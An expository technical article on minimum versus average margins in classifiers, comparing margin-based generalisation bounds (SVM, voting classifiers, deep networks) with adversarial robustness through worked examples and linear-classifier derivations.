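# Minimum and average margins in deep networks: generalisation and adversarial robustness

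## What minimum and average margins are, and what is claimed about them

A classifier is a function that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, a digit classifier assigns each scanned digit to one of the numerals 0 to 9. Most classifiers in current use, including deep neural networks, compute a score for every class and predict the class with the highest score. The decision boundary is the set of points in input space where the prediction changes from one class to another, and the margin at a data point is the point's distance to that boundary.

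A classifier has one margin for each point in a data set, so comparing two classifiers requires a summary of their margins. The minimum margin is the smallest margin over the data set, and the average margin is the mean. Wu and Yu (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness*, argued that ordinary training raises the minimum margin but lowers the average, and that this leaves accurate networks easy to attack. Guo and Zhang (2021) repeated the argument in their survey, *Recent Advances in Large Margin Learning*, linking the minimum margin to accuracy on new data and the average margin to resistance to attack. These links can be partly checked from the definitions alone.

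### Generalisation and attack

Training adjusts the numbers inside a classifier, called its weights, to lower a loss, which measures error on a set of labelled examples. Generalisation is how well the classifier does on new data from the same source, which is what matters in use. The generalisation gap is the difference between accuracy on the training data and accuracy on new data. Large networks can often fit every training example, in which case the gap equals the error rate on new data.

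An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier changes its answer. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces demonstrations against linear spam filters to 2004. In 2013 two groups independently showed how to construct such inputs for neural networks by following the gradient of the network's output. NIST considers adversarial training one of the most promising defences. It perturbs each training example within a fixed radius to raise the loss, then fits the weights to the perturbed example with its correct label. Networks trained this way lose some accuracy on ordinary inputs.

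### Three quantities with one name

The distance defined above is the input margin, or simply the margin. It is positive if the classifier labels the point correctly and negative if not. For a correctly labelled point, it is the length of the shortest perturbation that changes the prediction. For a mislabelled point, its size is the distance the point would have to move to leave the wrong region. Length is usually Euclidean, but work on attacks also uses other norms, such as the largest change to any single coordinate. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Frontiers* that a model can withstand small changes spread over a whole image and still be much weaker against changes to a few pixels.

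The output margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) calls it the logit margin, logits being a network's raw scores. It has the same sign as the input margin but different units. Multiplying all the scores by ten makes every output margin ten times larger but leaves the boundary, and therefore every input margin, unchanged. Theorists therefore usually normalise the output margin by dividing it by some measure of the size of the weights. The hidden margin is the distance to the boundary measured in the representation that one of the network's layers computes from the input. Mouton, Theunissen and Davel (2023), in *Input margins can predict generalization too*, remark that researchers use the word "margin" for all three, "often confusingly".

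Output margins and input margins are loosely connected. Suppose that, near a correctly classified input, the correct class's lead over any other shrinks by at most L per unit of distance, where L is a local Lipschitz constant. An output margin of g then guarantees an input margin of at least g/L, provided that L still holds that far from the input. For a linear classifier the bound is exact. For a network the input margin may be larger than the bound, and L varies between inputs, so the points with the largest output margins need not be the farthest from the boundary. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024) found correlations of up to 0.86 between the two margins in some networks trained for robustness, but this result need not hold for other networks. Yan, Guo and Zhang (2019) warn in *Adversarial Margin Maximization Networks* that a large hidden margin does not guarantee a large input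 margin, because the layers in between distort distances.

Computing the input margin of a deep network exactly is intractable in general, so researchers bound it from above and below. An attack that succeeds with a perturbation of length 0.3 shows that the margin is at most 0.3. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation up to some radius changes the prediction, so the margin is at least that radius.

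### Linear classifiers and the support vector machine

For a linear classifier the calculation takes two lines. Take two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, and let the classifier predict the sign of w·x, leaving out a constant term for simplicity. The boundary is the hyperplane w·x = 0. A perturbation z carries x onto it when w·z = −w·x. Since |w·z| can never exceed ‖w‖‖z‖, the perturbation must have length at least |w·x|/‖w‖, and a step of exactly that length straight along w suffices. So

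distance from x to the boundary = |w·x| / ‖w‖,

and the signed margin is y(w·x)/‖w‖. *DeepFool* (2015), one of the standard attack algorithms, extends the same step to networks: it replaces the network with a linear approximation around the current input, moves to the boundary of the approximation, and repeats until the prediction flips.

Data are separable, for a given kind of classifier, if some classifier of that kind labels every point correctly. On separable data many linear classifiers usually do so, and the hard-margin support vector machine (SVM), which dates from the 1990s, is the one with the largest minimum margin. Finding it looks like an awkward problem, since it means maximising the smallest of the ratios yᵢ(w·xᵢ)/‖w‖. But the length of w has no effect on the boundary, so one may rescale w until the smallest yᵢ(w·xᵢ) equals exactly 1. The minimum margin is then 1/‖w‖, and making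 it large means making ‖w‖ small:

minimise ‖w‖ subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training point i.

The training points exactly at the minimum margin are the support vectors, and they alone determine the boundary. Removing any other training point does not change the solution, however many such points there are and however far away they lie. By contrast, an objective based on the average margin gives a point far from the boundary as much weight as one right next to it.

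### How the two summaries relate to robust accuracy

Write mᵢ for the margin at point i, out of n points. Then

minimum margin = the smallest of m₁, …, mₙ

average margin = (m₁ + … + mₙ)/n.

Wu and Yu use this signed average in the NeurIPS workshop version of their paper. In the longer version, they average the absolute values, so a point deep inside the wrong region raises the average instead of lowering it. The two averages are equal if the classifier makes no errors, but they could differ greatly on a data set where it mislabels nearly half of the images, as one of their networks does.

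Robust accuracy at radius ε is the share of points that stay correctly classified under every perturbation of size up to ε. A point passes that test when its margin exceeds ε. Hence

ρ(ε) = (number of points with mᵢ > ε) / n,

where ρ(ε) stands for robust accuracy at ε. Plotted against ε, this is a curve that starts at ordinary accuracy and can only fall. It contains the whole margin distribution, apart from how far the misclassified points lie on the wrong side.

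Robust accuracy is 100% exactly when every margin exceeds ε, so a positive minimum margin is the radius at which the curve of robust accuracy against ε first drops below 100%. It gives no information about how steeply the curve falls after that. If the classifier mislabels even one point, the minimum margin is negative and the curve never reaches 100%. This is usually the case on test data, so the minimum margin is mostly useful for training sets.

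The average margin corresponds to an area. A correctly classified point with margin mᵢ adds 1/n to the height of the curve from radius 0 up to radius mᵢ, and nothing beyond. It therefore adds mᵢ/n to the area underneath. A misclassified point adds nothing at any radius. Summing over the points gives

area under ρ from 0 to ∞ = (1/n) Σ max(mᵢ, 0),

which is the average of the margins with the negative ones set to zero. (Wu and Yu's signed average equals this area minus the total distance of the misclassified points divided by n; their unsigned average equals the area plus the same amount.) Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *MACER*, rely on the identity when they score defences by average certified radius. The certified radius of a point is a lower bound on its margin, they count misclassified points as zero, and the mean is the area under the curve of certified accuracy.

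A curve that can only fall, with a known area beneath it, cannot be high far out. Call the area A. Every point at distance ε or more from the boundary, on the correct side, contributes at least ε to the sum of the margins, so the share of such points is at most A/ε. This is Markov's inequality, and it gives

ρ(ε) ≤ A/ε.

A low average margin rules out high robust accuracy against large perturbations. For example, if the average margin is 0.2, at most 40% of the points can withstand perturbations of size 0.5.

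The inequality can also be used to check published figures. For one standard network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Wu and Yu report an average margin of 1.01 and a robust accuracy of 87.52% at radius 2.0. With that average, the inequality limits robust accuracy to at most 50.5%. Both reported figures are estimates. The average may be too low because it comes from a Lipschitz lower bound like the one above, and the robust accuracy may be too high because it comes from an attack that can miss perturbations that exist. Both errors widen the gap between the reported accuracy and the limit.

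A high average margin is much less informative than a low one. It gives a guarantee only if the individual margins also have an upper bound. If no margin exceeds M, the points within ε of the boundary contribute at most ε each to the average A, and the remaining fraction ρ(ε) contribute at most M each, so ρ(ε) ≥ (A − ε)/(M − ε) for any ε below M. A few enormous margins in the data make M so large that this guarantee is nearly useless.

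### Five points

Small numbers make the difference plain. Suppose that three classifiers label the same five points correctly, with these margins:

| Classifier | Margins | Minimum | Average | Robust accuracy at 0.5 | Robust accuracy at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 100% | 0% |
| B | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 4.6 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 20% | 20% |
| C | 0.05, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0.05 | 1.61 | 80% | 80% |

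A and B have the same average margin, yet at radius 0.5 an attacker can defeat B on four of the five points and A on none. B's average is as high as A's only because one point lies far from the decision boundary. C has the smallest minimum margin of the three but is still far more robust than B at both radii, because its minimum reflects only one vulnerable point. C also has a higher average than A but is less robust at 0.5. Neither the minimum nor the average margin therefore ranks the three correctly by robustness at that radius.

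There may be no single right order of robustness, because the order can change with the radius. Classifier A is the most robust of the three at radius 0.5 and the least robust at 1.5. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) gives a similar example, in which one classifier is perfectly robust at ε and wrong everywhere at 2ε, while another is 50% robust at both radii. Scionis and colleagues also found changes in order among real defences. They re-ranked published defences for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, at radii beyond the usual benchmark's, and 17 of them moved by at least five places under Euclidean perturbations.

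The weakness shown by classifier B, a toy example, has a formal counterpart in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024). The paper studies classifiers that label many noisy copies of an input, choose the most common label, and derive a certified radius from the share of copies that received it. It proves that a classifier that gives every input the same label can reach an arbitrarily large average certified radius, given enough noisy copies. Such a classifier has no decision boundary, so the inputs it labels correctly are infinitely far from one, and this outweighs its errors on every other class. In one example with two equally common classes, the constant classifier scores higher than one that labels 90% of the noisy copies of every input correctly, once the number of copies is somewhat above 200. The paper recommends reporting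 the distribution of certified radii instead of the average.

### The claim and its source

Guo and Zhang make the claim while discussing regularisers, which are terms included in a training objective to enlarge margins. A regulariser can act on the smallest margin in the training set or on the sum of all margins. Guo and Zhang write that maximising the minimum improves generalisation, which they call "uncontroversial, at least for SVMs", while a term based on the average favours adversarial robustness. They support the second claim by noting that researchers typically evaluate robustness by the average size of the perturbation needed. This argument rests on how researchers usually measure robustness, and it is weaker after Sun and colleagues' result than it was in 2021. Guo and Zhang also concede that plain averaging gives poor accuracy on unperturbed inputs, because a few "extremely robust"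 samples dominate the sum, as they do for classifier B.

They credit Wu and Yu with the idea that a trade-off between the two margins "might exist". They also cite an earlier paper by Yan, Guo and Zhang, which both of the survey's authors co-wrote. Yan and colleagues argued that averaging the margin over the training set may be suboptimal for generalisation, because the theory they relied on points to the smallest margin.

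Wu and Yu make stronger claims in some places than in others. In their abstract, they say that deep models maximise the minimum margin to achieve high accuracy and thereby lose average margin and robustness, and they call this trade-off intrinsic. They support this with margins they tracked while six models trained, and with a theorem by Soudry and colleagues, who proved that gradient descent on separable data drives a linear classifier towards the hard-margin SVM. The theorem is an instance of implicit bias, the tendency of a training algorithm to reach some error-free solutions and not others even though the objective does not require it. In the body of the paper, Wu and Yu write that they "do not claim minimum margin always contradicts average margin", and that highly symmetric toy data sets show no conflict. For example, if one class has a point at +1 and the other a point at −1 on a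 line through the origin, the linear classifier with the best minimum margin also has the best average margin. In the workshop version, they also report that robust training methods can break the trade-off.

Put together, the claim has four parts, and any of them could fail while the others hold:

1. The minimum margin governs generalisation.
2. The average margin governs adversarial robustness.
3. Ordinary training raises the minimum margin and lowers the average margin.
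4. The conflict between them is inherent.

"Governs" is ambiguous in the claims about generalisation and robustness. It could mean that a theorem bounds test error in terms of the minimum margin, that networks with larger minimum margins tend to be more accurate, or that enlarging a given network's minimum margin makes it more accurate. Each reading needs different evidence, and a true bound can still be too loose to explain any difference between real networks. The type of margin also matters, because a theorem about normalised output margins only indirectly supports a statement about distances in input space.

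Only the claim about robustness can be partly assessed from the definitions alone. If robustness means the area under the whole curve, the average margin determines it, provided negative margins count as zero. If it means robust accuracy at a chosen radius, as it usually does in benchmarks, the average margin gives an upper bound and little else. Some theorists instead define robustness by the minimum margin. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, define a network's "robustness margin" as the minimum over the data set. On that definition, a training procedure that maximises the minimum margin makes the network more robust, which is the reverse of what Wu and Yu conclude.

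Ordinary training's effect on the two margins is an empirical question. While a network still mislabels some training points, its minimum margin is negative, and part of any rise merely reflects the network learning to label those points correctly. Changes in the minimum margin are therefore more informative after the training error reaches zero.

"Inherent" could mean that, on realistic data, no classifier of the given kind has both a large minimum margin and a large average margin, or only that the usual training procedure fails to find such a classifier. Wu and Yu's remark about robust training fits the second, weaker reading better. The conflict between margins also differs from the more familiar trade-off between robustness and accuracy, which concerns two kinds of accuracy and which NIST also calls inherent. One trade-off can be inferred from the other only if both of the "governs"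 claims are true.

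## What statistical learning theory proves about margins and test error

The first part of the claim, that the minimum margin governs generalisation, comes from statistical learning theory, which studies how well a classifier's performance on a sample predicts its performance on new data. In a typical theorem, if n training examples are drawn at random from some source, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in a given family has a test error (its error rate over the whole source) no higher than its training error plus an extra term, which grows with the richness of the family and shrinks as n grows. Theorists call this uniform convergence, because one draw of the data has to be representative for every classifier in the family at once.

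### Why a wide gap limits the error

One measure of richness is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers in d dimensions, it is d + 1. If such a classifier fits the training data without error, its test error is at most a constant times (d ln(n/d) + ln(1/δ))/n. *A Fine-Grained Understanding of Uniform Convergence for Halfspaces* (Kontorovich and Larsen, 2026) proves that in two or more dimensions, no better guarantee holds for all such classifiers. When d exceeds n, the guarantee places no useful limit on test error. Yet *Near-Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Support Vector Machines* (Grønlund, Kamma and Larsen, 2020) points out that SVMs often do well then, even when the data is mapped into infinitely many dimensions.

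Requiring a margin changes the count. Suppose that k points lie within distance R of the origin, and that for each of the 2ᵏ ways to label them, some unit vector w achieves a margin of at least γ on all k points. Adding up the k inequalities yᵢ(w·xᵢ) ≥ γ gives

kγ ≤ w·(Σ yᵢxᵢ) ≤ ‖Σ yᵢxᵢ‖.

Now pick the labels by tossing coins. The cross terms cancel on average, so the expected squared length of the sum is Σ‖xᵢ‖², which is at most kR². At least one labelling must therefore produce a sum no longer than R√k. For that labelling kγ ≤ R√k, and so

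k ≤ R²/γ².

This bound does not depend on the number of dimensions. If R = 1 and γ = 0.1, linear classifiers with that margin can label at most 100 points in every possible way. Few labellings of a dataset allow a wide margin, so a classifier that separates real data with one is unlikely to have done so by luck.

Bartlett and Shawe-Taylor turned this idea into the first SVM bound of its kind in 1999. If every training point has a margin of at least γ, then with probability at least 1 − δ

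test error ≤ C · ((R²/γ²) ln²n + ln(1/δ)) / n,

where C is a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified. Only the ratio R/γ matters, since doubling every coordinate doubles both.

Later work has mostly reduced the bound's logarithmic factor. With R = 1, γ = 0.1 and n = 10,000, R²/(γ²n) is 1%. Setting C to 1 for comparison and ignoring the term in δ, the 1999 bound is 85%. Grønlund and colleagues replaced ln²n with ln n, which lowers the bound to 9.2%. *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces* (Larsen and Schalburg, 2025) reduced the factor further to ln(eγ²n/R²), which gives 5.6%. A matching lower bound shows that, up to a constant factor, no guarantee covering every linear classifier with margin γ can be better, because on some distributions one of those classifiers has test error that high.

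Hanneke and Kontorovich (2020), in *Stable Sample Compression Schemes*, proved a tighter bound for the SVM's own solution. Its test error is at most a constant times R²/(γ²n) + ln(1/δ)/n, with no logarithm on the first term, and only the constant can be improved. In the example, the first term is 1%. Halving the margin would raise it to 4%, and a margin of 0.01 would raise it to 100%, where the bound no longer limits the test error.

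Their method uses the fact that deleting training points that are not support vectors does not change the solution of the SVM from the previous section. It also gives a bound with explicit constants. For example, if an SVM separates 10,000 training points and only 100 of them are support vectors, then with 99% confidence its test error is at most 3.1%.

Hanneke and Kontorovich recall that, in the worst case, no learning method can guarantee an expected error below a constant times min(d, R²/γ²)/n, where d is the dimension, R is the radius of the data, γ is the margin and n is the number of training examples. The margin therefore gives a better guarantee than the dimension only when R²/γ² is smaller than d. For data in ten dimensions, a margin of one tenth of the radius makes R²/γ² equal to 100, so it doesn't improve the guarantee.

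### From the smallest margin to the margin distribution

Everything so far depends on the single worst training point. One mislabelled example makes the data inseparable, or leaves only a sliver of a gap, and the bound becomes useless. More general bounds let the theorist choose a threshold γ and pay for the points that fall short of it. Write K(γ) for the share of training points with margin at most γ. Then, roughly,

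test error ≤ K(γ) + (a complexity term that falls as γ grows).

Raising γ lowers the complexity term but increases K(γ). The bound holds for every γ at once, so one can choose the best value after seeing the data. The minimum margin is the special case in which γ is the largest value for which K(γ) is zero.

Schapire and colleagues proved the first such bound in 1998, for voting classifiers, which combine many simple classifiers by weighted vote. For these classifiers, the margin is the weighted share of correct votes minus the weighted share of wrong ones. According to *Improved Margin Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers* (2025), Schapire and colleagues attributed the accuracy of voting classifiers to larger margins on the training data. Breiman, whose boosting experiments became the main evidence against that explanation, sharpened the bound for the case K(γ) = 0, and Gao and Zhou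 proved a single bound covering both cases in 2013. *Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers over Finite Hypothesis Sets* (2025) proves the first version that is tight up to constants, for voting classifiers built from a finite set of simple classifiers.

For linear classifiers the tight version is Larsen and Schalburg's. With R = 1 and K short for K(γ), it reads

test error ≤ K + C · ( √( K · ( ln(e/K)/(γ²n) + ln(e/δ)/n ) ) + ln(eγ²n)/(γ²n) + ln(e/δ)/n ).

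Larsen and Schalburg refined a strategy from Schapire and colleagues that makes the counting argument concrete. The strategy is to project the data and the weight vector w at random into k dimensions, then round the projected w to a grid. If k is about 1/γ² times a logarithm, the rounding shifts most points' margins by less than γ/2, so those that started with margin γ stay on the correct side. The grid contains only about eᶜᵏ vectors, for some constant c. A guarantee for a finite set has an error term proportional to the logarithm of the set's size divided by n, which here is of order k/n, or 1/(γ²n) up to the logarithm. A wider margin allows coarser rounding and therefore a smaller grid.

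Suppose that 20 of 10,000 training points have margins just above 0.01, and the rest have margins just above 0.3. We again set C to 1 and drop the terms in δ. With γ at the minimum, 0.01, γ²n equals 1 and the bound is 100%. With γ at 0.3, K is 0.2%, the square root contributes 0.4% and the last complexity term 0.9%, so the bound is about 1.5%. For linear classifiers, the lower part of the margin distribution can therefore give a much tighter bound than the minimum margin does for the same classifier and data.

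### A bound that contains the average margin

The average margin also appears in a bound on test error. Olfat and Aswani (2018), in *Average Margin Regularization for Classifiers*, consider two-class classifiers that predict the sign of a score h(x), where the score never exceeds c in size. Let J be the average of yᵢh(xᵢ) over the training set. This is an average output margin, and for a linear classifier with a weight vector of length 1 it is also the average distance to the boundary. For any weight ζ between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

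test error ≤ ζ(1 − J/c) + (1 − ζ)K(γ) + 4𝓡/γ + √(ln(log₂(4c/γ))/n) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)),

for every γ up to c. 𝓡 is the Rademacher complexity of the family, which measures how closely its best member can match random labels on n points.

The proof replaces the error count, in which each mistake counts as 1, with an upper bound that is easier to handle. The straight line 1 − yh(x)/c is at least 1 on every mistake and never negative, so its average, 1 − J/c, is never below the error rate. The ramp that falls from 1 to 0 as the margin goes from 0 to γ has the same property and leads to K(γ). Any weighted average of the two also works.

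A larger J and a smaller K(γ) each lower the right-hand side of the inequality, and nothing in the theorem prevents a classifier from having both. The inequality therefore does not contain the trade-off between minimum and average margin that Olfat and Aswani describe. The right-hand side is also linear in ζ, so for a given γ it is smallest either at ζ = 0, where it is the ordinary margin-distribution bound, or at ζ = 1. For example, if J/c is 0.6 and 5% of the points fall below γ, the first two terms add up to 5% at ζ = 0, 22.5% at ζ = 0.5 and 40% at ζ = 1.

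Using the average can improve the bound by at most a factor of two. At ζ = 1 the best choice of γ is c, which makes the leading terms 1 − J/c + 4𝓡/c. Every point with a score margin of c/2 or less contributes at least 1/2 to the average of 1 − yh(x)/c, so K(c/2) is at most 2(1 − J/c). The ordinary bound with γ = c/2 is therefore at most twice the best bound that uses the average.

A real conflict could still arise when a training procedure has to choose one classifier for one data set, and Olfat and Aswani construct a distribution on six points that can produce a data set where this happens. The conflict comes from the geometry of those points and does not depend on Olfat and Aswani's bound. The bound is relevant, however, to the division of roles that Guo and Zhang proposed, because it relates the average margin to accuracy on new, unattacked data.

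### Bounds for deep networks

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, carried the margin-distribution bound over to deep networks, using output margins. Leaving out logarithms, constants and the term in δ, their result is

test error ≤ (share of training points with output margin at most γ) + B·S/(γ√n),

where B is the typical length of an input and S is the network's spectral complexity. To compute S, take for each layer the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector, multiply these factors together, and then apply a correction for how far the weights lie from a chosen reference network.

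Dividing by S normalises the output margins. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) stresses that the bound would be invalid without this step, since anyone could make it as small as they liked by scaling up the weights. Bartlett and colleagues trained one network design on CIFAR-10 twice, once with the true labels and once with random labels, which no network can predict on new images. The raw output margins of the two networks looked alike, but after normalisation the network trained on random labels had clearly smaller margins.

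The product of the stretching factors is a Lipschitz constant for the whole network, so dividing an output margin by it gives, up to a small constant factor, a lower bound on the input margin. The bound can be far below the true input margin, because it assumes that every layer stretches the same perturbation by its maximum factor.

A bound that uses the smallest input margin directly comes from Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks*. Suppose that every training point has an input margin above γ. Cover the space of inputs with balls of radius γ/2. Any two points in the same ball are at most γ apart, so a new input that shares a ball and a true class with some training point gets the correct label. Errors are confined to combinations of ball and class that the training set missed. If N balls suffice and there are Y classes, the generalisation gap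 is at most about

√(2 ln 2 · Y · N / n).

The bound does not include the network's depth or width, which Sokolić and colleagues present as an advantage over earlier bounds. This theorem matches the first part of the claim more closely than the others here. Guo and Zhang cite it when they conclude that large margins benefit deep networks.

The bound can require a very large number of training examples because it depends on the number of balls, N. If the data fill a smooth k-dimensional surface, N grows like (1/γ)ᵏ, so halving the margin multiplies the required number of examples by 2ᵏ, compared with 4 for a linear classifier. With ten classes, a ten-dimensional surface, a margin of 0.5 and the surface's size constant set to 1, bringing the bound down to 10% takes about 1.5 billion examples. The argument still works when a training point is close to the boundary, as long as another training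 point of its class in the same ball has a margin above γ. A bound based on the share of low-margin points would therefore be just as natural as one based on the minimum margin.

### A bound through the average distance to the boundary

von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, take the average margin itself as their measure of complexity. They define a classifier's class stability as the expected distance from an input to the decision boundary, over the distribution of the data. The distance is unsigned, so mislabelled inputs count as positive. Class stability is thus the average margin as Wu and Yu compute it in the longer version of their paper, except that the average runs over the whole source instead of a finite sample.

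Their main theorem concerns a finite family F of two-class classifiers, each with class stability above S, where the logarithm of the family's size is at least n. This logarithm roughly corresponds to the number of parameters, p. Under mild regularity conditions, and a strong one on the data, the Rademacher complexity of the family is at most a constant times the largest of

1/√n,  (√c/S)·√(p/(nd)),  and 2·exp(−dS²/(8c)).

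Here d is the dimension of the data and c describes their spread. A larger average margin reduces the second and third quantities, which tightens the bound on test error.

The condition on the data, called isoperimetry, rules out cases like the five-point example in the previous section, where a single distant point gave classifier B a high average margin. It requires that any quantity that changes by at most one unit per unit of distance deviate from its mean by t or more with probability at most 2·exp(−dt²/(2c)). Distance to the boundary is such a quantity. With d = 1,000, c = 1 and an average margin of 0.3, at most about 3 inputs in 100,000 have a margin below 0.15. In this setting the average is a good guide to the lower part of the distribution, on which the older bounds depend.

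The same concentration limits where the theorem is useful, because the signed distance to the boundary also has to stay close to its mean. If a classifier puts half of the inputs in each class, that mean must be near zero, and a short calculation shows that the average margin is at most roughly 4√(c/d). With a margin this small, the theorem's bound does not shrink as n grows. On a single isoperimetric distribution, only a classifier that puts almost every input in one class can have a much larger average margin. The problem does not arise when each class forms a separate cluster, and von Berg and colleagues note that their framework extends to mixtures of isoperimetric distributions.

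They use the theorem to derive what they call a law of robustness. Suppose the labels are noisy enough that no classifier in the family has a test error below some positive level. Then any classifier whose training error is clearly below that level must have a small average margin, unless p is of the order of n times d. For 60,000 images of 784 pixels each, n times d is about 47 million, though the relevant dimension may be smaller than the number of pixels. In this result, the average margin a classifier must lose to fit its training data depends on the size of the model. That counts against the inherent conflict described in the fourth part of the claim, at least for large networks. But a large p is only a necessary condition for fitting the noisy data with a large average margin, and the theorem does not show that training finds such a classifier when one exists.

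von Berg and colleagues also trained networks of increasing width on MNIST and CIFAR-10 until they fitted at least 99% of the training labels. Estimated class stability rose with width, in step with test accuracy. Width could be driving both, and the networks for which they plot the comparison reached only about 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Still, the average margin rose along with accuracy, where the claim would lead one to expect a fall.

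### What an upper bound cannot settle

Margin bounds are upper limits on test error, so a classifier with a bound of 20% may still be more accurate than one with a bound of 5%. The bounds rule out high error when the margin is large, but a classifier with a small margin may have high or low error. They also do not predict how enlarging a given classifier's margin would change its test error.

The Perceptron, an algorithm from 1958, cycles through the training data, adds yᵢxᵢ to the weight vector whenever it mislabels point i, and stops after a full pass without mistakes. It doesn't try to maximise the margin, so its own minimum margin may be tiny. Yet Hanneke and Kontorovich proved that its final classifier satisfies the same R²/(γ²n) bound as the SVM, up to constants, where γ is the largest margin that any linear classifier achieves on the data. This is because when γ is large, the Perceptron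 makes few mistakes before it stops, at most R²/γ² if the boundary passes through the origin. In this theorem, γ therefore describes how easy the data are to separate, rather than the margin of the classifier that the Perceptron finds.

The bounds also don't establish which summary of the margins is the right one, since valid theorems use the minimum, the share below a threshold and the average. Larsen and Schalburg call their bound tight in the sense that no bound depending only on γ, K(γ), n and δ can improve on it by more than a constant factor. The matching lower bound relies on distributions constructed for the proof, and test error on real data may be much lower. A bound that used more information about the margins or the data could also be lower.

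There is also evidence that the bounds for deep networks can rise with more training data while test error falls. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, trained five-layer networks on MNIST training sets of different sizes until 99% of the examples had an output margin of at least 10. Test error fell in proportion to n^−0.43, where n is the number of training examples. The bound of Bartlett and colleagues, and a similar one by Neyshabur and colleagues, rose at least as fast as n^0.68, because the product of the layers' stretching factors grew about as fast as n. Ten times as much data cut the error by a factor of 2.7 and raised the bounds by a factor of almost 5. The networks were trained on one example at a time, and the bounds behaved better with larger batches.

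Nagarajan and Kolter then proved that uniform convergence itself can be the problem. They constructed settings, including one with a linear classifier, in which gradient descent reliably finds classifiers with test error below some small ε. Even when they restricted the family as far as possible, to the classifiers that gradient descent produces from different draws of the training data, uniform convergence gave a bound of at least 1 − ε on the gap between training and test error. This is because, for a typical training sample, the family includes a classifier trained on a different sample that misclassifies nearly every point in the first sample, despite its low test error. They attribute this to learned boundaries that are simple on a large scale but have "microscopic complexities" with little effect on test error.

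The objection has limits. Nagarajan and Kolter themselves add that uniform convergence may still work when training includes explicit regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) accepts that uniform convergence is necessary for a classification problem to be learnable at all, but agrees that it may fail to explain why one algorithm succeeds on one distribution. Margin bounds also need not rest on uniform convergence. Hanneke and Kontorovich's result for the SVM applies only to that algorithm's output, and even in that simple setting it improves on the best possible uniform bound by a logarithmic factor. No comparable result covers the deep-network bounds above. Von Berg and colleagues write that their own bound is still uniform, though it depends on large-scale properties of the classifier and the data, and they leave open whether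 this dependence is enough to avoid the objection.

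## What each objective selects in a linear classifier

The margin bounds do not show which classifier results from training for a large minimum margin or a large average margin. For linear classifiers, a few lines of algebra give the exact answer. As before, the classifier predicts the sign of w·x, with no constant term. Let w have length 1, so that the margin at point i is yᵢ(w·xᵢ), and let zᵢ = yᵢxᵢ. This reflects each negative example through the origin and leaves the positive examples in place. The margin at point i is then w·zᵢ.

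### Two weighted sums of the same points

The average margin is w·z̄, where z̄ is the mean of the zᵢ. The dot product of a unit vector with a fixed vector is largest when the two point the same way, so the best direction for the average margin is

w ∝ Σ yᵢxᵢ,

and the largest possible average is ‖z̄‖. Any other w achieves ‖z̄‖ times the cosine of the angle between w and z̄. If the classes are equally large, z̄ is half the difference between the class means, so the boundary is perpendicular to the line joining the means.

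Pelckmans, Suykens and De Moor, in *A Risk Minimization Principle for a Class of Parzen Estimators*, derived this rule from the average margin and pointed out that statisticians already used versions of it for other reasons. The rule needs only one pass over the data. On 13 benchmark data sets, a version that first maps the inputs into a richer space was slightly less accurate than the competing methods, but the difference was not significant.

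For the minimum margin, the problem is to minimise ‖w‖ subject to w·zᵢ ≥ 1 for every i. At the solution, no small change can shorten w without breaking a constraint. This means that

w = Σ αᵢzᵢ, with every αᵢ ≥ 0, and αᵢ = 0 wherever w·zᵢ > 1.

These are the first-order conditions, and because the problem is convex, any w that meets them is optimal. Only support vectors can have a positive weight αᵢ. The average-margin solution is a sum of the same form, but it weights every training point equally.

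The two solutions also differ geometrically. The convex hull of the zᵢ is the set of all their weighted averages, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. The average-margin solution points from the origin to the mean z̄, while the SVM solution points from the origin to p, the nearest point of the hull. Because p is a weighted average of the zᵢ, the smallest w·zᵢ is at most w·p for any unit vector w, and w·p is at most ‖p‖. The direction of p reaches this limit because, seen from the origin, the whole hull lies on or beyond the plane through p perpendicular to that direction. The largest possible minimum margin is therefore the distance from the origin to the hull.

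### Intercepts and distant points

Most classifiers used in practice include a constant term, or intercept, and predict the sign of w·x + b. The SVM copes with this, but the average margin does not. With n₊ positive and n₋ negative examples, the average margin becomes

w·z̄ + b(n₊ − n₋)/n.

With 60 positive and 40 negative examples, every unit added to b raises the average by 0.2, so the average has no maximum, and a large enough b labels every training input positive. With classes of equal size, b cancels out and the objective does not determine the intercept. Averaging unsigned distances, as Wu and Yu do in their longer version, is worse because a very large b then raises the average even when the classes are equal in size.

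Olfat and Aswani combine the average margin with the usual SVM loss, the hinge loss, which is max(0, 1 − output margin) for each point. Their objective is the average hinge loss minus μ times the average output margin, plus a penalty on ‖w‖². As b grows, the hinge loss on the smaller class also grows, which can stop b from increasing without limit, but only if μ is at most n₋/(n₊ − n₋), where n₋ is the number of examples in the smaller class. With nine examples of one class for every one of the other, the objective has no minimum once μ exceeds 1/8.

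Distant points can distort the average-margin solution even without an intercept, because each point contributes to the sum in proportion to its distance from the origin. Suppose that nine positive examples lie at (0, 1) and one at (100, −10), and that the negative examples are their mirror images through the origin. The SVM's solution is proportional to (0.11, 1) and separates the data, with every point at a margin of 0.99. The average-margin solution is proportional to (100, −1). It has an average margin of about 10 but mislabels 18 of the 20 training points. Wu and Yu guard against this by capping each point's margin at a fixed value in their regulariser.

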